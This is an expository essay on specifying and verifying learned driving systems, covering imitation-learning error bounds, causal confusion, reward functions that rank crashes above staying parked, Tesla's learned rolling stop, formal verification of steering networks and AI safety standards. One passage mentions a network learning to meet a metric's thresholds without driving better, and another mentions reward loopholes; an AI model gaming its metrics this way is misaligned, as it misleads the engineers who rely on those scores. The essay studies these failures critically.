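The standards assume that engineers can list the ways a component might fail. According to *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026), the best-performing end-to-end policies fit this assumption least well.

### Whom the network imitates

Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with a learned neural network in cars that customers drive. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk about the older software, in which engineers had written rules such as "Stop when the light is red" into hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In the same passage, Tesla engineer Shroff describes adding a network that "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done". Tesla described version 12 as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" (quoted by Chen in the online magazine Inverse). The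 company introduced it first for city driving and completed the switch at the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

This kind of training is called *imitation learning*, and its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*. Developers record what drivers saw and did, then train the network to respond the same way. Guan and colleagues find that imitation learning remains the dominant method because recordings of human driving are plentiful.

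Without written rules, the choice of recordings partly takes the place of a requirement. Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) reports that Tesla's planner had analysed 10 million clips from customers' cars by early 2023 and needed at least a million to work well. Musk has said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, so somebody has to decide which driving is good. Such decisions have side effects that a written rule would not. A developer who removes every clip of speeding to favour legal speeds may also remove most examples of merging into fast traffic.

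Demonstrations from a good driver can also teach a network unsafe behaviour. In simulation, developers often generate demonstrations with a program that has the exact position of every road user, including those hidden from the car's cameras. Such a program can safely pass parked vans at 50 km/h when nobody is behind them. A network trained to imitate it from camera images learns to pass parked vans at the same speed, even though it cannot detect whether someone is behind them. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish how well an expert drives from how well a learner with ordinary sensors can imitate it.

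### Small errors over a long drive

Write *π\** for the demonstrator's policy, *π* for the learned one and *ℓ*(*s*, *π*) for the difference between their actions in situation *s*. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

E[*ℓ*(*s*, *π*)], with *s* drawn from the situations that *π\** gets into.

Once the network is driving, its own actions determine which situations come next. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so they rarely demonstrate how to return from the edge. If the network drifts to the edge, its next action is more likely to be wrong because it was trained on few examples of how to return.

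Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Suppose that a drive consists of *T* decisions, that each costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and that the network disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction *ε* of the demonstrator's situations. If *J* is the expected total cost of a drive, then

*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π\**) + *T*²*ε*.

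At ten decisions per second, one minute of driving involves 600 decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, if each error added one penalty point and did not affect later decisions, the expected total penalty would be 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 points. The bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 points.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation for the square. The network makes its first error at decision *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). If it is completely lost from then on, all *T* − *t* + 1 remaining decisions are wrong. Summing over *t* for the one-minute drive gives an expected total of about 149 wrong decisions, which is less than half the bound but some 250 times the naive figure. Under these assumptions, the network makes at least one error in 45% of drives.

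Real cars usually do better because most mistakes are recoverable. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the penalty when the expert drives from then on, the total added penalty over *T* steps is at most *uTε*, provided that *ε* is the error rate in the situations the network itself gets into. With *u* = 5, the one-minute drive gets at most 3 extra penalty points. The value of *u* is small for drifting ten centimetres on an empty road and very large for turning into oncoming traffic. The imitation loss does not measure *u*, so two networks with the same loss can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

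The same paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples. The network drives, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the training data and retrain. Under the paper's assumptions, total error then grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². Ghalan and colleagues used DAgger for a small steering network in a simulator. Whenever the car wandered, a conventional steering program supplied the correction, and they repeated the process until the car stayed within 0.67 metres of the lane's centre. On a real road, however, nobody can ask a driver to demonstrate the right action in the middle of a developing crash. The 2020 paper also shows that, in the worst case, querying an expert does no better than plain imitation.

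*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look benign. It also proves that plain imitation avoids this if the expert's data are spread widely enough. These theorems don't estimate how often cars go wrong in practice. But they imply that a safety engineer learns little from a low average loss without also knowing which recoveries the demonstrations contain.

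All the bounds also start from *J*(*π\**), the cost of the demonstrator's own driving. A perfect imitator of people who tailgate will tailgate.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also match its demonstrators for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings, the light is almost always on when the driver is braking, so A can predict braking very well from the light, while B has to predict it from the pedestrian in the road. Both achieve a low loss, but on the road A does not start braking when it should, because it relies on a light that comes on only after the car brakes.

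This is *causal confusion*, in which the network mistakes an effect of the driver's action, or something that merely accompanies it, for the cause. The dashboard example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two versions of a driving network differed only in whether they received the car's recent positions:

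| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Interventions while driving | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions while driving | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The version with history predicted human actions better but drove worse. The collision counts vary so much that they would be weak evidence on their own, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. In the game *Pong*, a network given its previous action as input predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but scored fewer points.

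*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common mistakes in learned driving. In the *copycat problem*, a network that is given its past actions learns to repeat the last one. In the *inertia problem*, a network that is given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light makes 300 decisions at ten per second, and 299 of them are to stay put. A network that never moves off again would still get 99.7% of those decisions right.

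More data of the same kind will not help, because using the shortcut improves a network's predictions on such recordings. With underspecification, by contrast, the data fit several solutions and chance determines which one the network learns. De Haan and colleagues propose training a network that can work with any subset of its inputs. To find out which inputs matter, they then let different versions drive, or ask an expert about the cases on which the versions disagree. The method assumes that the input divides into separate factors, and 20 factors already allow about a million subsets. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still calls the problem a standing hazard. Researchers have found a fix for each form of the problem, or fallen back on labour-intensive expert queries as in DAgger, but nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

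### Rewards that favour a crash over a parked car

In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, instead of from demonstrations. A formula called the *reward function* gives it points after each step, and the aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total. The reward function serves as the specification and, unlike a million video clips, is short enough to read.

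*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 publications on automated driving, ten of them in detail, and proposes eight checks. Four detect outright faults: rewards for driving style instead of results, rankings that contradict what people prefer, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a network could exploit. The other four detect warning signs: a missing consideration, a consideration counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

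The ranking check needs only arithmetic. Compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car. Three of the reward functions give these totals:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

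In the CARLA example, the car earns one point per metre, so it has 500 points when it crashes after 500 metres. It gets 3 more for its speed and loses 2 for leaving its lane. It loses only 0.00002 points for the total damage to the car, which is what it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Of the nine functions for which Knox and colleagues could make this comparison, seven scored the crash higher.

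The intersection reward gets the order right, so they asked how much risk it would accept. Let *p* be the share of safe arrivals at which attempting the trip scores the same on average as staying parked:

−1 = 0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.835.

This reward favours setting off as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. At about 20 metres per crossing, that is one collision every 0.11 km. The strictest of the nine functions allowed one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

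None of this shows that any car on the road has such a reward. The reward functions come from research in simulators, one of them from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of many trips. Researchers also have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a network that still drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the network improves. This keeps the aid to learning separate from the statement of what the developers want, which the eight detailed papers that rewarded driving style did not do.

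Thirteen of the 19 publications included driving style in the reward. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward until the trained network drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way is fitted to one training program and one simulator, and may produce different driving behaviour with others.

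Rewards are hard to write even with careful design. Knox and colleagues tried to score progress as the share of the route completed. Under that score, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway does as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although they would much rather have the second taxi. They also suggest expressing everything in money, so that developers need not invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, and leaving all other costs aside, a car should refuse a trip worth $20 to the passenger when the risk of a death exceeds one in 580,000. Many people will dislike this calculation, but it makes the trade-off explicit, so they can dispute it.

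### Preferences and benchmarks

Later work mostly uses rewards to refine a policy already trained by imitation. Guan and colleagues describe the likely sequence as pre-training on large collections of driving video, imitation, further training on safety and preference feedback, and validation. One recent system, WAM-Flow, receives simulator rewards for safety, progress and comfort. Developers still have to weigh progress against safety, so they still face the question of what crash rate a reward would allow. Guan and colleagues add that a network may learn to meet a metric's thresholds without driving better.

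Instead of writing the formula, developers can ask people to compare pairs of drives and fit a scoring function that gives the preferred drive the higher score. This function has the same problem as the brake light example. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a study of three robot tasks in which scoring functions relied on the wrong features even with large numbers of comparisons. In driving, raters might prefer cautious drives that also happen to be slow, and the score might then reward slowness on a motorway slip road as well as near a school. Guan and colleagues note that raters' answers also depend on their instructions and on how the scene is presented. Knox and colleagues see no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right one, though the parked-car test also works on learned rewards.

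Finally, developers train many versions and have to choose one. The test that takes the least effort is *open-loop*, in which the network plans a path for a recorded scene and a program measures its distance from the path the human took. If the human overtook a cyclist and the network would have waited behind, the network scores worse for a choice that may have been safer. The recording also continues unchanged whatever the network plans, so the test doesn't show how the network would recover from its own mistakes. In a *closed-loop* test, the network drives in a simulator and other road users react to it. This reveals poor recovery, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is. Guan and colleagues report that the two tests can rank networks differently, so a developer who changes the benchmark may release a different version.

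Counts of human interventions have their own bias, because they measure how often the car does something its driver won't tolerate. A driver who rolls through stop signs is unlikely to intervene when the car does the same. One such figure, from a tracking website cited by Fortune, is 40 miles of city driving per critical intervention for a new version of Tesla's software, up from 21.

### A learned rolling stop

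In August 2023, Elon Musk streamed a drive in a Tesla Model S running version 12 of the company's software. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that at one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Musk said that no line of code told the car to stop at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

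Eighteen months earlier, Tesla had recalled a rolling stop that its engineers had programmed. This time there was no list of conditions to withdraw. Whether the car malfunctioned depends on what counts as its design intent:

| Candidate for the intent | What it asks for | Is the roll a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | Do what drivers usually do | No |
| Imitation loss | Differ from them as little as possible | No |
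| Reward | Collect the most points | Depends on the weights |
| Traffic law | Stop completely | Yes |
| Company policy before the 2022 recall | Roll slowly under set conditions | No, if they hold |
| Company policy after regulators insisted | Stop completely | Yes |

The loss can strongly favour rolling across the line, even though the law requires a stop. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 recorded drivers cross at 8 km/h and five stop. A network that minimises the squared difference in speed will cross at 7.96 km/h, with an average squared error of about 0.3. If it stopped, its error would be about 64.

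A reward can teach a car either to stop at a stop sign or to roll through it, depending on a weight that the developer may have chosen without thinking about stop signs. If the car loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and a full stop takes three extra seconds, it loses 3 points by stopping. It therefore scores higher by rolling through if the penalty for failing to stop is 1 point, and by stopping if the penalty is 10.

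Tesla's extra training complicates the first two rows of the table. If the company added clips of full stops, the data contain both full and rolling stops. If equal numbers of drivers stop and roll at 8 km/h, the prediction that minimises squared error is 4 km/h, a speed nobody demonstrated or wanted. Many newer planners avoid such averages by proposing several paths and choosing one, but they need a criterion for choosing. Musk did not say in his remarks how Tesla handled this, so the roll in the video could be imitation that persisted despite the extra training or an ordinary error.

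The news site Teslarati, citing Isaacson's book, reports that US safety officials were already studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy human habits that don't strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

Later records document traffic violations but not their causes. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed 82-year-old Stephen Field in New Jersey. These data do not establish whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot,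 and a car that misses a stop sign altogether is not copying drivers who slow down for one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. Many human drivers also speed there, but the agency has only begun to evaluate the claim, which is based on three links to video footage.

For a safety engineer, company policy is the most useful candidate in the table, because a company can write it down before training and someone is accountable for it. Its weakness is that the company can also change it, and the same network at the same intersection then goes from working to malfunctioning with no change to its parameters. But a regulator can still require that "the car's speed reaches zero before the line", and a tester can check this at any stop sign, whatever the network learned from the drivers it was trained on.

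## Partial specifications and data requirements for learned components

Salay and Czarnecki call a constraint such as "the car's speed reaches zero before the line" a *partial specification*, because every output must satisfy it but more than one output may do so. They want engineers to write the strongest partial specification they can for each learned component and to add written requirements for its data.

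In the notation used earlier, a complete specification should allow only acceptable actions, so *S*(*x*) ⊆ *N*(*x*). A partial specification usually rules out only clearly unacceptable actions, so *N*(*x*) ⊆ *S*(*x*). A component that violates such a specification is certainly wrong, but one that meets it may still be unsafe.

### Constraints on a pedestrian detector

Salay and Czarnecki treat a pedestrian detector as a function *F* that takes an image *I* and answers "yes" or "no". The general form of a constraint is a pair of conditions, a *precondition* on the input and a *postcondition* on the input and output together:

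for every *I*, if *I* meets the precondition, then (*I*, *F*(*I*)) meets the postcondition.

For example, the precondition might be that the lens is clean and the scene is brighter than a set level. The postcondition might be that the detector answers "yes" only if the image contains an object of plausible height. If the lens is dirty, this constraint allows any answer.

Two special forms suit a detector that only answers "yes" or "no":

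- **A sufficient condition** obliges the detector to answer "yes" whenever it holds. The upright figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head failed as a definition of a pedestrian, but it works here because a sufficient condition doesn't have to cover everyone.
- **A necessary condition** must hold whenever the detector answers "yes". Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.

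A litter bin and a person in a wheelchair both meet the second condition but not the first. The specification allows either answer for them, so the detector has to rely on what it learned. The conditions also hold only with high probability. A mannequin meets the first although it is not a person, and a tall adult with a child on their shoulders nearly violates the second.

An *invariant* is a change *g* to the input that should not change the output, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*. For example, a pedestrian should still be classified as a pedestrian if the image shifts one pixel to the right, or if the snow, season or lighting changes. An *equivariant* is a change *g* to the input that should produce a matching change *g′* in the output, so *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g′*(*F*(*I*)). If a detector draws a box around each pedestrian and the image shifts ten pixels to the right, the boxes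 should also shift ten pixels to the right.

Testers can check an invariant without knowing whether the image shows a pedestrian, because they only compare the detector's answers before and after a change to the image. This is very useful for a task that nobody can define. But a detector that always answers "no" satisfies every invariant, so engineers need other requirements too. Invariants also need limits on how much the image can change. Applying a one-pixel shift 1,000 times to an image 1,000 pixels wide moves the pedestrian out of the picture, but the invariant still requires a "yes". Adding enough snow causes the same problem.

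Engineers can use partial specifications throughout development. They can choose a type of network that handles shifted images by design, add a penalty to the loss for outputs that break a constraint, or generate snowy versions of existing images. They can also check outputs while the car is driving. In one of Salay and Czarnecki's examples, a car falls back on the height rule when its learned detector has low confidence, and treats any object under 8 feet as a pedestrian who might move unpredictably. If the car applied this rule all the time, it would treat every bollard and bin as a pedestrian too.

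### The grounding problem

The sufficient condition looks precise when written in formal logic. An image meets it if it contains an object with parts *l*, *l′*, *a*, *a′*, *t* and *h* such that

Leg(*l*) ∧ Leg(*l′*) ∧ Arm(*a*) ∧ Arm(*a′*) ∧ Torso(*t*) ∧ Head(*h*), with *l* ≠ *l′* and *a* ≠ *a′*,

and the parts connect in the right way. But the formula still leaves "Leg" and "Arm" undefined in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. The symbols refer to one another, and none of them refers to anything a camera measures.

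Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing a body in a form closer to the image, such as a wire frame or a *deformable part model*, which represents a person as a set of parts that can shift relative to one another. A program can try to fit such a model to the pixels, and a person can look at the model and see what it covers. Developers still train part of the model on examples, but they accept it as a specification because it meets their four criteria: it covers a large set of cases, has a formal meaning, lets a person grasp where the set ends, and lets a program draw inferences from it. An ordinary neural network does not meet the third criterion.

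The height rule is easier to ground because a laser scanner can measure height. Engineers can write constraints in terms of physical quantities that sensors measure, such as distance, speed and size. Many of the easily checked constraints rely on these quantities, so they do little to establish what an object is.

### Deciding whether to use machine learning

Salay and Czarnecki propose adding a decision gate at the start of software development. For each safety requirement, engineers would ask whether a programmed component could meet it acceptably. If so, they would have to use one.

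"Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this test because nobody can state the conditions completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes, in their view, because laser and radar sensors with conventional signal processing can do it. The second requirement is also stronger, because every pedestrian is an obstacle. If the car only has to avoid hitting people, engineers can program obstacle detection and use the learned detector to improve the car's behaviour within the limits set by obstacle detection. But if a collision with one of two obstacles is unavoidable, the car must identify which one is a person.

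A stronger rule of this kind restores *S*(*x*) ⊆ *N*(*x*), provided that avoiding an obstacle is always acceptable. The steel gantry is a counterexample to that assumption, and steam and drifting plastic bags may be too. Engineers using obstacle detection must therefore still decide which obstacles matter, and the answer depends on speed. At 10 km/h in a car park, unnecessary braking does little harm and the simple rule works well.

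The gate also favours programming even when a learned component would make fewer dangerous mistakes. This preference was easier to defend in 2018, when learned perception was less accurate. The gate requires separate components, so engineers can't apply it inside an end-to-end network, although they can put a programmed obstacle check after one.

### Requirements for the data

The second half of Salay and Czarnecki's proposal is a written specification of the dataset. It should require the data to cover the inputs the component will receive, with more examples of high-risk situations so that the network makes fewer errors there. Engineers can borrow methods from conventional testing by dividing the inputs into categories, combining the categories and paying special attention to the boundaries between them.

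Suppose a team distinguishes three levels of light, three kinds of weather and four kinds of pedestrian: walking, in a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle and partly hidden. That makes 36 combinations, and a reviewer can see that the list omits crouching pedestrians. But if the team adds five more characteristics with three values each, the number of combinations rises to 8,748, and 100 images of each would total almost 875,000. Most teams will have to choose which combinations matter, and the written list lets others question their choice.

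Some gaps in a dataset are easy to fill. For example, if a program adds snow to a labelled photograph, the label still applies. Salay and Czarnecki call such cases *known unknowns*, because engineers can derive the right answer from examples they already have. Salay and Czarnecki are less sure how to handle situations unlike anything in the dataset, and suggest searching for rare events in simulation and detecting unfamiliar inputs on the road.

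Testing against data also conflicts with how ISO 26262 treats failed tests. For programmed software, each failed test is serious, since programmers can correct every error they know about. A learned component normally fails some tests, and retraining may replace those failures with others. Salay and Czarnecki therefore set a maximum error rate according to the integrity level, much as engineers already do for hardware. They also want engineers to analyse why a test passed, because a network may give the right answer for the wrong reason.

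### Requirements from human eyesight

An invariant for snow or frost needs a limit on how much the component must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases that limit on human decisions. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

To put changes as different as frost and blur on a common scale, they measured how much visual information survives each change and subtracted that from 1, so 0 means no visible loss of quality and values near 1 mean that almost nothing is left. They used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to choose eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, image compression and two kinds of colour change.

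About 2,000 people then looked at photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. For each change, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and had five people judge every image, but nobody saw two versions of the same one. A statistical test located the point at which people's answers got worse. For frost, this produced two requirements:

- **Preserve correctness.** For changes up to 0.84, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
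- **Preserve predictions.** For changes up to 0.91, the network must keep its original answers as often as it does for barely visible changes.

The second requirement needs no labels, and it can reveal instability that the first one misses. One of the seven networks ranked second for preserving accuracy on compressed images but last for preserving its answers, because it got different images wrong after compression.

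None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the drops in accuracy were often small. Within the frost limit, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.57% to 99.07%, which more than doubled its error rate. The accuracy of the best network for frost fell from 99.74% to 99.54%.

The verdict on all 13 is harsher than the evidence warrants. A network passes with 95% confidence only if its loss of accuracy plus a margin for sampling error is zero or less. In the worked example for noise, that margin is about one percentage point, so ResNet-50 would have had to score about a point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. This was impossible because it already got 99.53% of the clean ones right. The size of each loss is more informative than whether the network passed.

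The requirements are also weaker than the slogan suggests. They apply to averages, so a network may fail to recognize a car that every person can see, as long as it newly recognizes another. They compare a network's performance on altered images with its own performance on clear ones, so a network that is equally bad on both passes. The limits also hold only for images like those used in the experiments. With the small, coarse images of another dataset, people's accuracy held only up to 0.61 for frost. An engineer setting such limits for pedestrians would need to run new experiments with images from the car's own cameras.

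In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 14 kinds of image change, each ranging from no change to complete distortion. They found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had shown. Some kinds of change affected people in similar ways, so one experiment might cover several of them.

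### Proofs about aircraft networks

Hu and colleagues tested samples of altered images. Engineers can instead use *formal verification* to prove that a network meets a constraint for every input in a set, including untested ones.

An early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had computed its advice from a mathematical model of encounters and stored it in a very large table. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. One statement was, roughly, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

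ACAS Xu avoided the grounding problem because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so engineers could write "close and straight ahead" as ranges of numbers. They also had a reference for what the networks should do, the lookup table that the networks were trained to approximate. Each network had only about 300 neurons, which kept the proofs manageable. A driving network that works from camera images has none of these advantages.

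### Proofs about steering from camera images

Ghalan and colleagues attempted such proofs in 2026 for four small end-to-end steering networks in the CARLA simulator. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. On each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h), and the network controlled only the steering.

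To describe fog without defining it, they rendered the same view twice, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_fog − *x*_clear), with *s* between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has one unknown number, the strength *s*, instead of thousands of independent pixels. It tracks the possible range of *s* through the network and computes a range that is certain to contain the steering output, though this range may be wider than the actual range of outputs.

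A toy network shows why this can reveal more than a test. Its steering change is max(0, 2*s* − 1) − *s*. This is zero at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, so tests in clear air and in full fog find nothing wrong, but it is −0.5 at *s* = 0.5. A crude calculation takes the range of each term separately, 0 to 1 for both, and gives a range of −1 to 1 for the result. This range includes the true worst case but exaggerates it. Cutting the range of *s* into four pieces narrows the result to between −0.75 and 0.25. Ghalan and colleagues used a tighter method called CROWN and cut the range into 16 pieces.

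They also needed a limit on the steering error. The car has 0.67 metres of room on either side of its lane. At speed *v*, with wheelbase *L*, a constant steering error Δ*δ* that lasts for a time *T* moves the car sideways by

*y* = *v*²*T*²Δ*δ* / (2*L*).

With *T* = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the car's 0.67 metres. They chose this *T* from the highway drives and kept it for the arterial. The proof had to show that the average steering error caused by fog over the whole route stays below this 0.84-degree limit for any combination of fog strengths along the way.

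The results compare the proofs with actual drives in the simulator:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained in clear conditions | Kept its lane, proved | Left its lane, not proved | Left its lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained in all conditions | Kept its lane, proved | Kept its lane, proved | Kept its lane, proved |
| Arterial, trained in clear conditions | Left its lane, not proved | Left its lane, not proved | Left its lane, not proved |
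| Arterial, trained in all conditions | Kept its lane, not proved | Kept its lane, not proved | Kept its lane, proved |

The proofs and drives agree in 10 of 12 cases, and no car driven by a network with a proof left its lane. In the other two cases, the car stayed in its lane, but the verifier found patterns of fog or darkness that varied from place to place and pushed the average error about 20% over the limit. Real fog is also patchy, but it rarely forms the one pattern that always pushes a car in the same direction.

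On the arterial, Ghalan and colleagues also report signs of failures "between the test cases". For the network trained in clear conditions, low sun produced an average error of 37% of the limit at full strength but 187% at a strength of 0.60. Fog showed the same pattern more weakly, with 69% at full strength and 101% at 0.41. They attribute the car's lane departures to these intermediate peaks, but the car left its lane at full strength, where the average error was well within the limit, and they did not drive at the intermediate strengths. Their measure therefore missed whatever went wrong on those drives, and the refusal to certify was right partly by luck.

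Averaging steering error over a route can hide a drift to the left on one stretch and to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single frame, but networks that drove cleanly failed that test. They then proved a bound on average steering error at selected points on the route, relative to how the same network steers in clear conditions. The bound does not prove that the car stays in its lane. One certified network used up its entire 0.67-metre margin when it drove in low sun.

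The proofs also cover only a limited set of images. An equal blend of a day image and a night image does not reproduce dusk. The blends contain no rain, which the simulator renders with random elements, and the proofs do not cover pedestrians, other traffic or braking. The largest of the four networks had about 102,000 artificial neurons and took a small, cropped image as input, because larger networks require more computation to verify. Ghalan and colleagues describe the method as a complement to simulation. Its main achievement is to turn "fog" into a set that a verifier can handle in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

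### Classes of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Standards committees have been slow to adopt such methods. The software part of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is also available verbatim as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

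In this technical report, ISO and IEC sort AI by how far existing standards cover it. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under those standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. For Class II, the standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knew of sufficient methods in 2024. One component can have parts in different classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic may belong to Class I, while the trained model is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

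A second scale describes what the AI does. The examples on the right are illustrative:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to brake |
| A2 | Works in the system but cannot make its decisions | A network looks for faults in the radar |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool proposes the braking threshold |
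| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions | A tool sorts test results |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Learned cruise control changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Lies outside the function and cannot affect it | A voice assistant runs on an isolated computer |

At level D, existing concepts suffice for every class. At the other levels, a Class II component needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which engineers have to work out for each application. They can use the classification to see when they need a further argument, but it supplies little of that argument. They assign a pedestrian detector to Class II or Class III according to whether they consider the available methods good enough, which is the question they started with.

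ISO and IEC attribute the difficulty to two familiar problems: training data and a loss function replace the formal specification, and adding training images to address one hazard may change how the network handles another.

A technical report can contain only information, but ISO and IEC are turning this one into a technical specification, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which can also contain requirements. The British standards body BSI describes the series as a guide for developers of safety-related systems, with the same scope as the report. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which is meant to contain the requirements, became an official project in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples, closed in April 2026.

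### ISO/PAS 8800 and its datasets

The counterpart for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. Nolte and colleagues quote its definition of an AI model as a construct that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This covers every trained network and some older expert systems that draw logical conclusions from stored facts, but excludes programs that only apply predefined rules. Nolte and colleagues prefer it to the definition in the European Union's AI Act, which could include almost any complex program. The ISO definition also makes incomplete specification a defining feature of an AI model.

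ISO follows an AI system from the derivation of its safety requirements through design, data, testing and safety analysis to monitoring on the road, where new findings can lead to retraining and renewed approval. The dataset has a life cycle of its own with seven steps. Applied to the pedestrian hidden behind parked cars, they might look like this:

1. *Safety analysis.* Ask what could happen if the images contain no hidden areas.
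2. *Requirements.* Demand a minimum number of labelled hidden areas for each type of street.
3. *Design.* Decide where and when to record them.
4. *Implementation.* Record and label the images.
5. *Verification.* Count the labels and check them against the requirements.
6. *Validation.* Ask whether the images suit the task.
7. *Maintenance.* Replace images as streets and vehicles change.

These steps give reviewers something to examine between the requirement "recognise pedestrians" and the network's millions of parameters. They can check the data requirements against the hazard and the data against those requirements. The link between the data and the trained network remains weak, because a network does not reliably learn everything its data contain. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that what is in the data "is likely learned, but not always perfectly".

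The first link has a different weakness. ISO leaves hazard analysis out of the document and refers engineers to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 instead. Nolte and colleagues point out that work on the AI system can begin only after someone has written the requirements for the whole vehicle. Engineers must trace the AI requirements back to these, but ISO offers no specific method. If the vehicle's requirements omit hidden pedestrians, a team can complete all seven steps properly and still produce a dataset that contains none.

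ISO sets out principles for a safety argument that each project has to make for itself, but does not prescribe error rates or tests that would make an AI system safe enough. It considers detailed requirements impossible given the range of applications and the pace of development. This position is sensible, but two manufacturers can follow ISO's document and set very different requirements for their pedestrian detectors.

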